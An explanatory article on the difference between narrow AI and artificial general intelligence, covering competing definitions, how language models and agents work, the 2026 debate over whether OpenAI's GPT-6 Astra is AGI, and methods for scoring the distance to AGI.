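# The gap between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence

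## What is the difference between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to machines that do things people use their minds for and to the attempt to build them. Narrow AI is built or trained for one kind of task, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks, roughly those that require thinking rather than strength or dexterity. Several companies have made AGI their stated goal. Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of AGI or a test for it, so two people who disagree about how far away it is may mean different things by the term. How far away AGI is also matters to some older arguments about other technologies, such as mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind to a computer.

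### Breadth and level

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It searched huge numbers of possible continuations and scored the resulting positions by rules its engineers had tuned for chess. AlphaGo, from the London laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), beat one of the best players of the board game Go in 2016. It used neural networks, programs made of many simple numerical units whose connections are set by training, and it was trained only on Go. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and does so better than the world's top scientists.

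None of these systems can do another's work. Deep Blue, for example, cannot even take a Go board as input. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, says that a narrow system performs well within its task but cannot apply what it has learned elsewhere, whereas an AGI would carry knowledge from one setting to another and pick up new skills without special retraining. Such a system could learn chess or structural biology as a student does, and could also draft a lease. DeepMind's AlphaZero falls in between. Its learning method was general enough to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game.

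Mastery of chess is a sign of general intelligence in a person but not in a machine, though people once took it as a sign in both. Chollet (2019) explains why in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that could also have been used to learn many other skills. The makers of a chess program can build in knowledge of the game or supply unlimited training data, which makes the program more skilled at chess without improving its ability to learn anything new. On this view, much of the intelligence in Deep Blue's play belonged to the people who built it.

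Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn, and it is separate from performance, which is how well the system does any one of them. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives two extreme examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that produce text by predicting it) were general but barely articulate. A single scale from "weak" to "strong" can't sensibly rank both.

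### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned about the effects automated military production might have on the balance of power. Gubrud defined the term as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. Under this definition, the systems need not be modelled on the brain or be conscious.

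The phrase went unnoticed until others came up with it again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in "2002 or so" under the provisional title "Real AI", which seemed too controversial. Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001. Goertzel was not wholly satisfied with the term, because no real intelligence is completely general. Even people are better at some kinds of problem than others, so generality can only be a matter of degree.

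The obvious alternative to the term "AGI" was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd label for a program that plays chess as well as Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for something else. John Searle had introduced it in 1980 for the claim that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", with understanding and other mental states. AGI is defined by what a machine can do, so a machine could be an AGI without having any inner life, and a conscious machine with little intelligence would fit Searle's description without being an AGI.

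"Human-level AI" is the nearest synonym for AGI, though it emphasizes the level of ability and only implies the breadth. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI that outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks. Goertzel and the other early users of the term AGI expected machines to progress from AGI to superintelligence, since they saw nothing special about the human level. Popular usage has since blurred the distinction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or when they are asking whether a machine is conscious.

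### Four kinds of definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by comparison with a person, reserving the term for systems that "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility refers to the range of a system's abilities, and proficiency to how good it is at them. The paper uses the psychology of human intelligence testing to draw up a list of ten abilities and a score. A system needs to match only one such adult, not the combined expertise of all of them. The definition is meant to identify "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and it leaves out physical skills and the kind of specialised know-how that earns money.

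ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of machine reasoning, instead defines AGI in its *ARC-AGI Series* as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The idea comes from Chollet, who defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains over some range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the new tasks depart from both. Suppose two systems become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after a million. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

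The best-known economic definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People outside the field already understand this yardstick. ARC Prize objects that it is the wrong one because it measures skill, which developers can buy. Another concern is that counting paid work may poorly capture or miss abilities with no clear price, such as emotional intelligence. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that a new statement of principles by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, focuses less on a future AGI and more on the present.

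In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed replacing a single threshold for AGI with "Levels of AGI", a grid with performance down the side and generality across the top. A system's level depends on the minimum standard it reaches on most tasks of the relevant kind, so a general system may do much better than its level on some of them. The examples below come from the paper and date from September 2023.

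| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | – | Calculator software | Software that passes small jobs to human workers |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other language models of 2023 |
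| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Not yet achieved |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly (spelling and grammar), Dall-E 2 (images) | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional (at first called "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | Artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

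Morris and colleagues place the calculator at the bottom of the grid, despite its superhuman arithmetic, because they do not count it as AI. They think the "Competent AGI" cell corresponds best to what many earlier writers meant by AGI, while OpenAI's threshold is closer to "Exceptional AGI".

Above the lowest levels, Morris and colleagues define their percentiles relative only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system rated competent at writing Finnish must match the median person fluent in Finnish. In its tests of mental abilities, the later DeepMind proposal by Burnell and colleagues instead compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The choice of group would completely change the result on a professional task such as drafting a contract, which the median contract lawyer can do but the median school-leaver cannot.

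The definitions also differ on autonomy. OpenAI's definition includes it, whereas Morris and colleagues grade it on a separate scale, from AI as a tool under full human control to AI as an independent agent. They also hold that demonstrating an ability is enough, so a machine that could do a job would count as capable of it even if the law forbade its use.

Morris and colleagues' grid is more useful for describing AI systems than for measuring them. They did not supply the tests that would place a system in the grid, or specify what share of tasks it must pass, though they expect that share to be very high but below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, adds that there is no settled procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote them.

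### One system, four verdicts

Suppose developers train an office system, at great expense, on each of several hundred desk occupations that together make up most economically valuable work. In every one, from bookkeeping to patent law, the system works unsupervised and outperforms 95% of the people who do the job. But it retains nothing from one day to the next, and when a new kind of job appears, the developers have to collect a hundred thousand worked examples and train it again.

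This system meets OpenAI's definition of AGI but not that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires ten abilities. It lacks one of them, the ability to store new information, which lets any educated adult retell on Tuesday a story heard on Monday. It also falls far short of ARC Prize's definition, since a new clerk would need only a few weeks and a few dozen cases to learn the unfamiliar job.

The office system's place in the Levels grid is less certain. It performs at the Expert level, and several hundred occupations are surely a wide range of tasks. But Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills a key prerequisite for generality, while leaving open whether a system must pass any particular task to count as general. The system is an Expert AGI if learning is optional, but if learning is required, it is classed as narrow AI along with a spelling checker, which seems a poor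 description of it.

Part of the trouble is that the grid has only two columns, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticise it for this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, describes their alternative, which has five degrees of generality based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. The office system would fit better somewhere on that scale.

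A system could also meet ARC Prize's definition but not the economic one. If it learned as quickly as a bright person but had so far been shown almost nothing, it would at first be useless in an office. The economic definition is the most relevant for predicting the effect on jobs, while speed of learning is a better guide to whether a machine will cope with situations its makers did not foresee.

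### How a language model works

Most of the current argument about AGI concerns large language models and the software built around them. A large language model is a neural network that its developers first train to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns a sequence of tokens into numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic, and gives every possible next token a probability. The network's weights are the numbers inside it that determine the result, and a large model has billions of them.

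At first the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. Training compares each prediction with the token that came next. If the network gave that token probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm calculates how the penalty would change with each weight, then shifts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty. The predictions become very good over trillions of tokens.

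A language model's training objective looks as narrow as Deep Blue's task, but Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that predicting text requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. For example, a network will better predict the last line of a worked sum if it can do the arithmetic.

Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions, reasons through problems and uses tools. They use examples of good answers, human judgements of which answer is better, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Many models now write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which takes extra computing each time they are used. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and the extra computing during use, and less from making models larger. The report puts the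 cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Information about the current task, such as the user's request, any documents and the conversation so far, reaches the model through its context window, which is the text and other data it can take into account at one time. The model produces a token, the software adds it to the context, and the model runs again. This process doesn't change the weights, so an explanation that a user gave on Monday has no effect on Tuesday unless other software saved it and put it back into the context.

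An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps, using tools and receiving the results. For example, when asked to repair a program, the model writes a command to run the program's tests. The surrounding software, called the harness in an evaluation, runs the command and adds the output to the model's context. The model then writes a correction, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The harness controls what information the model receives, what it can keep and which tools it has.

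A test result therefore describes a model and its harness together. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and people will use it whole anyway. They concede that, awkwardly, this makes the same model more or less intelligent depending on its harness, as if a person grew cleverer on being handed a calculator. The imaginary office system would change in the same way if it had a file for notes and an instruction to read them each morning. It could then retell Monday's story on Tuesday with no change to its weights.

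## Are today's leading systems still narrow?

A leading language model in 2026 can draft a lease, find the fault in a program and explain a blood test without being retrained for each task. Many introductions to AI still state that all existing AI is narrow, which was true for decades but does not describe these models. Whether any of them is an AGI is a separate and harder question, since a system can attempt a very wide range of tasks and still do many of them worse than people.

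GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows the range of tasks a leading system can do. According to OpenAI, it can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, build a website and test software. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. It can lay out a printed circuit board, and it helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Work at a computer is the only "one kind of task" that would cover all of this, and by that definition most office workers would also count as narrow.

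### From predicting text to doing tasks

Part of the explanation is the training data, which includes recipes, proofs, court judgments and computer programs. One set of weights has to predict all of this text. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

Language is also a way of giving instructions. Unlike Deep Blue, a language model can receive any request that someone can put into words, such as a request for a lease, so the set of things people can ask of it "becomes open-ended", as Agüera y Arcas says. For tasks the model is weak at, such as long multiplication, it can call another program and use the result.

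Musser points out that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

The best evidence that a leading model is more than a big bundle of narrow skills comes from tasks that nobody trained it to do. ARC-AGI-3 is one attempt to supply such tasks. It drops a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level. A sceptic might say that the later training on practice problems has only made the model into a bundle of skills, much like the imaginary office system, but it is hard to see how separate skills would produce this result. Small games are only one sort of novelty, though.

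### The claim that AGI arrived by 2023

Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had made a bolder argument in a 2023 essay, that AGI was already here. Their reason, as Musser recounts, was that the language models of the time could do things for which nobody had directly trained them. They accepted that the models had many flaws, such as inventing citations and making simple arithmetic errors, but compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though its successors soon far surpassed it.

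The comparison supports about half of their conclusion. Calling the models of 2023 narrow because they did many tasks badly would confuse breadth with level of performance, and Morris and colleagues also put those models in the "general" column of their grid, on its lowest rung. But ENIAC, given enough time and storage, could have carried out any calculation a modern computer can, whereas extra time alone would not have let a 2023 chatbot do what Astra does. Most definitions of AGI also require human-level performance, which the chatbots of 2023 did not reach across anything like the full range of tasks.

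Two pioneers of AGI research are unconvinced even by the systems of 2026. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. No human meets that standard, so it seems to describe something beyond AGI. Goertzel has been using Astra and says it only does faster what he could do alone, and that it lacks a creative spark. His complaint about creativity is serious, but his first objection is odd, because doing an expert's work faster is close to what many people mean by AGI.

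In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a more detailed case against the claim that AGI has arrived. They were answering Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. They take AGI to have originally meant robust competence in new and varied conditions. They argue that benchmark scores are weak evidence of this because developers can train on the benchmark itself or on very similar material.

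They also argue that the same behaviour can come from quite different processes. In a classic experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds then sorted pictures they had never seen, but this did not show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent study of judgements about news sources, language models often gave the same ratings as human evaluators. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a confident verdict.

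This is a good argument for harder tests but a weaker one against judging by behaviour, because giving a confident verdict on thin evidence is itself behaviour that a test can catch. Some of the reply may also be out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attributed AI's successes in mathematics to rapid recombination of known techniques, and noted that some of the problems solved had stayed open only because they were obscure. But in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had generated a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the most famous in mathematics.

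### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, revived the argument at the press briefing for Astra when he suggested that people might look back in a few years and decide that AGI was created "about this time", perhaps with this model. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

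When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term AGI no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a "mission-level" or spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026). He was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

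Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's claim as historical and compares Astra to the first smartphone, which began the smartphone era without the features of later phones. The argument is much the same as the one about ENIAC. It could be right even if Astra meets no definition of AGI, but nobody can check it today because it depends on what people will say in retrospect.

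On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI on Astra. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) covered his first such announcement of the year, in March. TechSpot recalls that he pointed then to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. R&D World also quotes him conceding that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia are "0%".

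OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). These ties are a good reason to want evidence for Huang's claim that AGI has arrived, though they don't make it false.

Neither executive named a test. The AGI Society, a research association, adds in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition. The Next Web disagrees about Brockman, saying he was using OpenAI's phrase for systems "generally smarter than humans". The phrase doesn't help much. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans it refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with what tools.

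OpenAI's public statements also differed. Its launch posts gave benchmark results and did not mention AGI, and Altman had recently dismissed the term on a podcast as "irrelevant marketing".

### Astra and the proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests for general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the decades. It stressed that none of these tests is generally accepted and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities they cover.

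The oldest test is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a person. For this test, the AGI Society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models and did not run a new trial of Astra. Passing may not prove much. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot of the 2010s that fooled some judges by posing as a thirteen-year-old boy, which made its mistakes easier to excuse.

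The comparison again relies on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. A neural network may pass too easily, because its designers can seldom explain a particular output in detail.

Other proposals ask for much more:

- The coffee test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* explains. Astra works through a computer, so it could not even begin unless someone connected it to a robot.
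- The robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree. High marks in examinations are only part of this, because a student also has to learn from the course over several years.
- The employment test, from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, requires machines to do the jobs that people do for pay. Astra's published results at office work come from set tasks, many of them short, and a job includes deciding what needs doing next.

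The newest standard on the list began as a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. At the end of 2024 they agreed on ten tasks for AI to attempt by the end of 2027. Some are fairly ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Others include learning a new video game within hours and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Three require work good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. They specified that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

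On launch day, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but wrote that, as far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten. Astra may well have come close on two of them. The levels of ARC-AGI-3 are in effect small video games, and the AGI Society reports that OpenAI says it used Astra to formalise and verify the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. Marcus could still argue that neither task has been met, because commercial games are far richer and the bet requires success on arbitrary proofs, not just one.

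ARC Prize did not treat its own test, ARC-AGI-3, as decisive and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because the "G" stands for "general".

Doubts about the scores continued into October, when Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported outside researchers' warnings that Astra's records owed too much to prompt tuning. On ARC-AGI-3, at least, the difference came from the harness, the software used to run the model. The same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, which is hardly an unfair advantage.

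### Breadth without reliability

Walsh also predicted, very likely correctly, that people would soon find "trivial things" that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure is enough to rule Astra out if AGI has to match every human cognitive ability. But if it only has to match people on most tasks, as Morris and colleagues propose, then judging Astra requires counting its successes as well as its failures.

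Unreliability is a bigger problem than the occasional silly mistake, because small errors add up quickly over a long job. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% chance of success, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes with an 80% chance. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will finish a ten-step job correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599).

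These failures make the system unreliable, but they don't make it narrow, just as a handyman who botches one repair in five isn't a specialist. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe current systems' gains as gains in "narrow competence", but "unreliable competence" would fit their evidence better.

The argument that AGI requires reliability is stronger. A person who can fill in a tax return can usually do it again the next year, so a machine that succeeds only half the time does not match that person. A fair test compares the machine's error rate with the human error rate on the same task, which is not zero.

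Johnson argues that Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition is a reason to leave the question open, and it counts against a confident "no" as much as against Huang's confident "yes". Huxiu argues that the disagreement itself shows AGI has not arrived, since a system that had achieved AGI would end the dispute. That doesn't follow either, because two people can agree about every one of Astra's test results and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

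### Feats of different systems

News reports tend to combine the achievements of separate AI systems, as if one machine had done everything. The AGI Society objects to this in the case of Navier–Stokes. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proposed proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. Even if the proof is correct, generating it shows what OpenAI can build and does not count as one of Astra's abilities. If the abilities of separate systems could be added together, Deep Blue, a translation program and enough other specialised software would have counted as an AGI long ago, because together they cover an enormous range of tasks.

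A collection of separate programs can't take an unfamiliar request, work out what it involves and send each part to the right program. A language model with tools can, at least sometimes. If it hands a chess position to a chess engine and uses the answer, it seems fair to credit the combination with good chess, just as we credit an accountant with sums done on a spreadsheet. The abilities of two separate models don't combine in this way unless a single system can use both.

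### Who has moved the goalposts?

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses sceptics of repeatedly moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence, and cites Marcus's ten tasks as an example. There is some support for this. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks, and three of them require a book, a screenplay or a discovery of prize-winning quality, so it would have to produce at least one of these. Hardly any human could do that. By contrast, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Marcus helped to develop, requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

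Marcus (2022) set an earlier, lower bar, offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five conditions, at least three of which would have to be met before anyone could say AGI had been achieved. They included understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and none required prize-winning work. The bar had risen by the end of 2024, well before Astra. The later list is also less strict than it looks, because Marcus and Brundage offered eight successes as strong evidence of generality and did not say that fewer would disprove it.

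Sceptics also ask for practical and social skills, which AI's own founders promised before language models existed. In 1970 one of those founders, Marvin Minsky, predicted machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight".

The standard for AGI has also fallen. Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, too early to have fitted them to Astra, but its first stage of AGI only has to act effectively "within a specific domain" under close supervision. Most people would call such a system narrow. OpenAI's 2018 economic definition set a far higher bar. Bauschard thinks Astra may well mark the start of an AGI era, but found no public evidence that Astra meets OpenAI's definition.

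## Can the distance to AGI be given as a single score?

A yes-or-no answer on whether Astra is an AGI would not show how far it still has to go. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues measured that distance with a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. They gave 27% to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 57% to GPT-5, released in August 2025. The result depends heavily on how one combines the scores for very unequal abilities, and another way of averaging almost the same scores gives GPT-5 about 24%.

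### Ten abilities worth ten points each

The scheme comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The theory is based on about a century of ability tests and on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who remember long lists of digits usually remember long lists of words too, the two tests probably measure a common ability. The theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones (such as reasoning or auditory processing) above them, and a single general factor at the top. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow it.

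Hendrycks and colleagues gave ten points to each of ten broad abilities and divided those points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes four points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two for theory of mind (working out what other people know) and one for adaptation. One theory-of-mind question asks whether a shopper carrying a can of crisps to the till is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. In the adaptation test, the system has to sort cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice was right or wrong.

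Some skills have a pass mark. The two points for common sense require, among other things, more than 85% on a published set of questions about everyday physical situations. In science, a top mark in each of up to two subjects earns one point. The marks come from American Advanced Placement exams, usually taken at the end of secondary school.

Other skills have only a description and some examples, and the tester judges whether the system can do the task. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as an advantage over a fixed set of questions, since testers can always use the best test available. But two competent testers could reach different totals, and the published totals don't include a margin of error.

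| Ability (10 points each) | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list just read | 2 | 4 |
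| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape in the mind | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a picture | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58% because of an addition error. Hendrycks and colleagues had entered five points for working memory in their summary, but the detailed marks added up to four.

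GPT-5 has what researchers call a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level in some areas and far below it in others. It earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. It scored zero for storing memories, because using the model did not change its weights. Human abilities are usually more even, since people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in the others.

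The score captures only part of this jaggedness. It reflects how far a model falls short in an ability, but not how far it exceeds the standard for full marks, because no ability can earn more than ten points. The AGI Society cites OpenAI's figure of 97.6% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so this result could not earn Astra more points than GPT-5 in that ability.

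Newer models have long superseded GPT-4 and GPT-5, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for these two. The figure of 57% is therefore out of date as a measure of how far AI is from AGI. Judging by its ARC-AGI-3 results, Astra would very likely gain points for on-the-spot reasoning, but those results provide little evidence about its hearing or memory.

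### When one ability is close to zero

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall with zero points for storing memories, and this kind of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) proposes changing the calculation instead. Adding up points assumes that great strength in one ability can make up for failure in another. Fourati thinks general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area because, for example, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory.

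The calculation uses the generalized mean. Write the ten scores as fractions *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, so that seven points out of ten becomes 0.7, and choose an exponent *p*:

M(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. Lowering *p* gives the weakest scores more influence, and as *p* approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

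Fourati used the earlier marks for GPT-5, with 0.5 for working memory:

- The ten scores add up to 5.8, so the arithmetic mean is 58%. The zero for storing memories costs GPT-5 ten points and does no further harm.
- A zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores were. To avoid this, Fourati replaces it with a floor of one millionth. The product of the ten scores is then about 0.000000009, and its tenth root is 0.16, or 16%.
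- For the harmonic mean, the reciprocals of the nine other scores add up to about 16.5, but the reciprocal of one millionth is a million. Ten divided by 1,000,016.5 is about 0.001%.

Fourati's final score averages M(*p*) over all exponents *p* from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve divided by 2. The table gives Fourati's results and the same calculation for an imaginary system that has full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth.

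| Exponent *p* | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Nine perfect scores and a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 81% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% | 25% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average from −1 to 1** | **7%** | **24%** | **38%** |

Nearly all of GPT-5's 24% comes from the positive exponents. The mean averages about 46% for exponents between 0 and 1 but only about 1% between −1 and 0, so the final score is roughly half of 46%. Fourati chose the range from −1 to 1 because lower exponents give every uneven system a score close to zero, while the arithmetic mean gives scores that are too high. That is a sensible reason to limit the range, but averaging from 0 to 1 would have addressed both problems about as well and given GPT-5 nearly twice the score.

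The measure also rises sharply when a missing ability first scores above zero. Had GPT-5 scored 1% for storing memories instead of zero, its ordinary average would have risen by 0.1 percentage points, but its coherence score would have risen from 24% to about 36%. Fourati raised the memory score to 30% and reported a substantial improvement; the same formula gives a coherence score of about 55%. Fourati considers this sensitivity a merit because fixing one critical weakness can make the whole system much more robust.

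That is quite plausible for memory, but the formula treats every ability the same way. An educated adult, deaf from birth, who got zero for auditory processing and full marks for everything else would score 90% on the original measure and 38% on Fourati's, the same as the system with amnesia. Yet few people would say that deafness makes a person's intelligence less general. Only some abilities are bottlenecks, and a formula that uses only the ten scores can't identify them.

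As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, are closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18%, depending on the version. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its score of roughly 6% on a hard reasoning test. These matches were always weak evidence, since a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. If that model still had no points for storing memories, its coherence score could not have exceeded 38%.

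### Weights, human tests and borrowed tools

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each broad ability ten points to reward breadth, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable. How the abilities are divided matters just as much. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are all learned at school. Counting them as one ability, and weighting the resulting eight equally, would lower GPT-5's score to 47%. Merging the three of the original ten that concern memory would instead raise it to 65%. Neither list is obviously worse than the original, so a difference of a few points between two models means very little.

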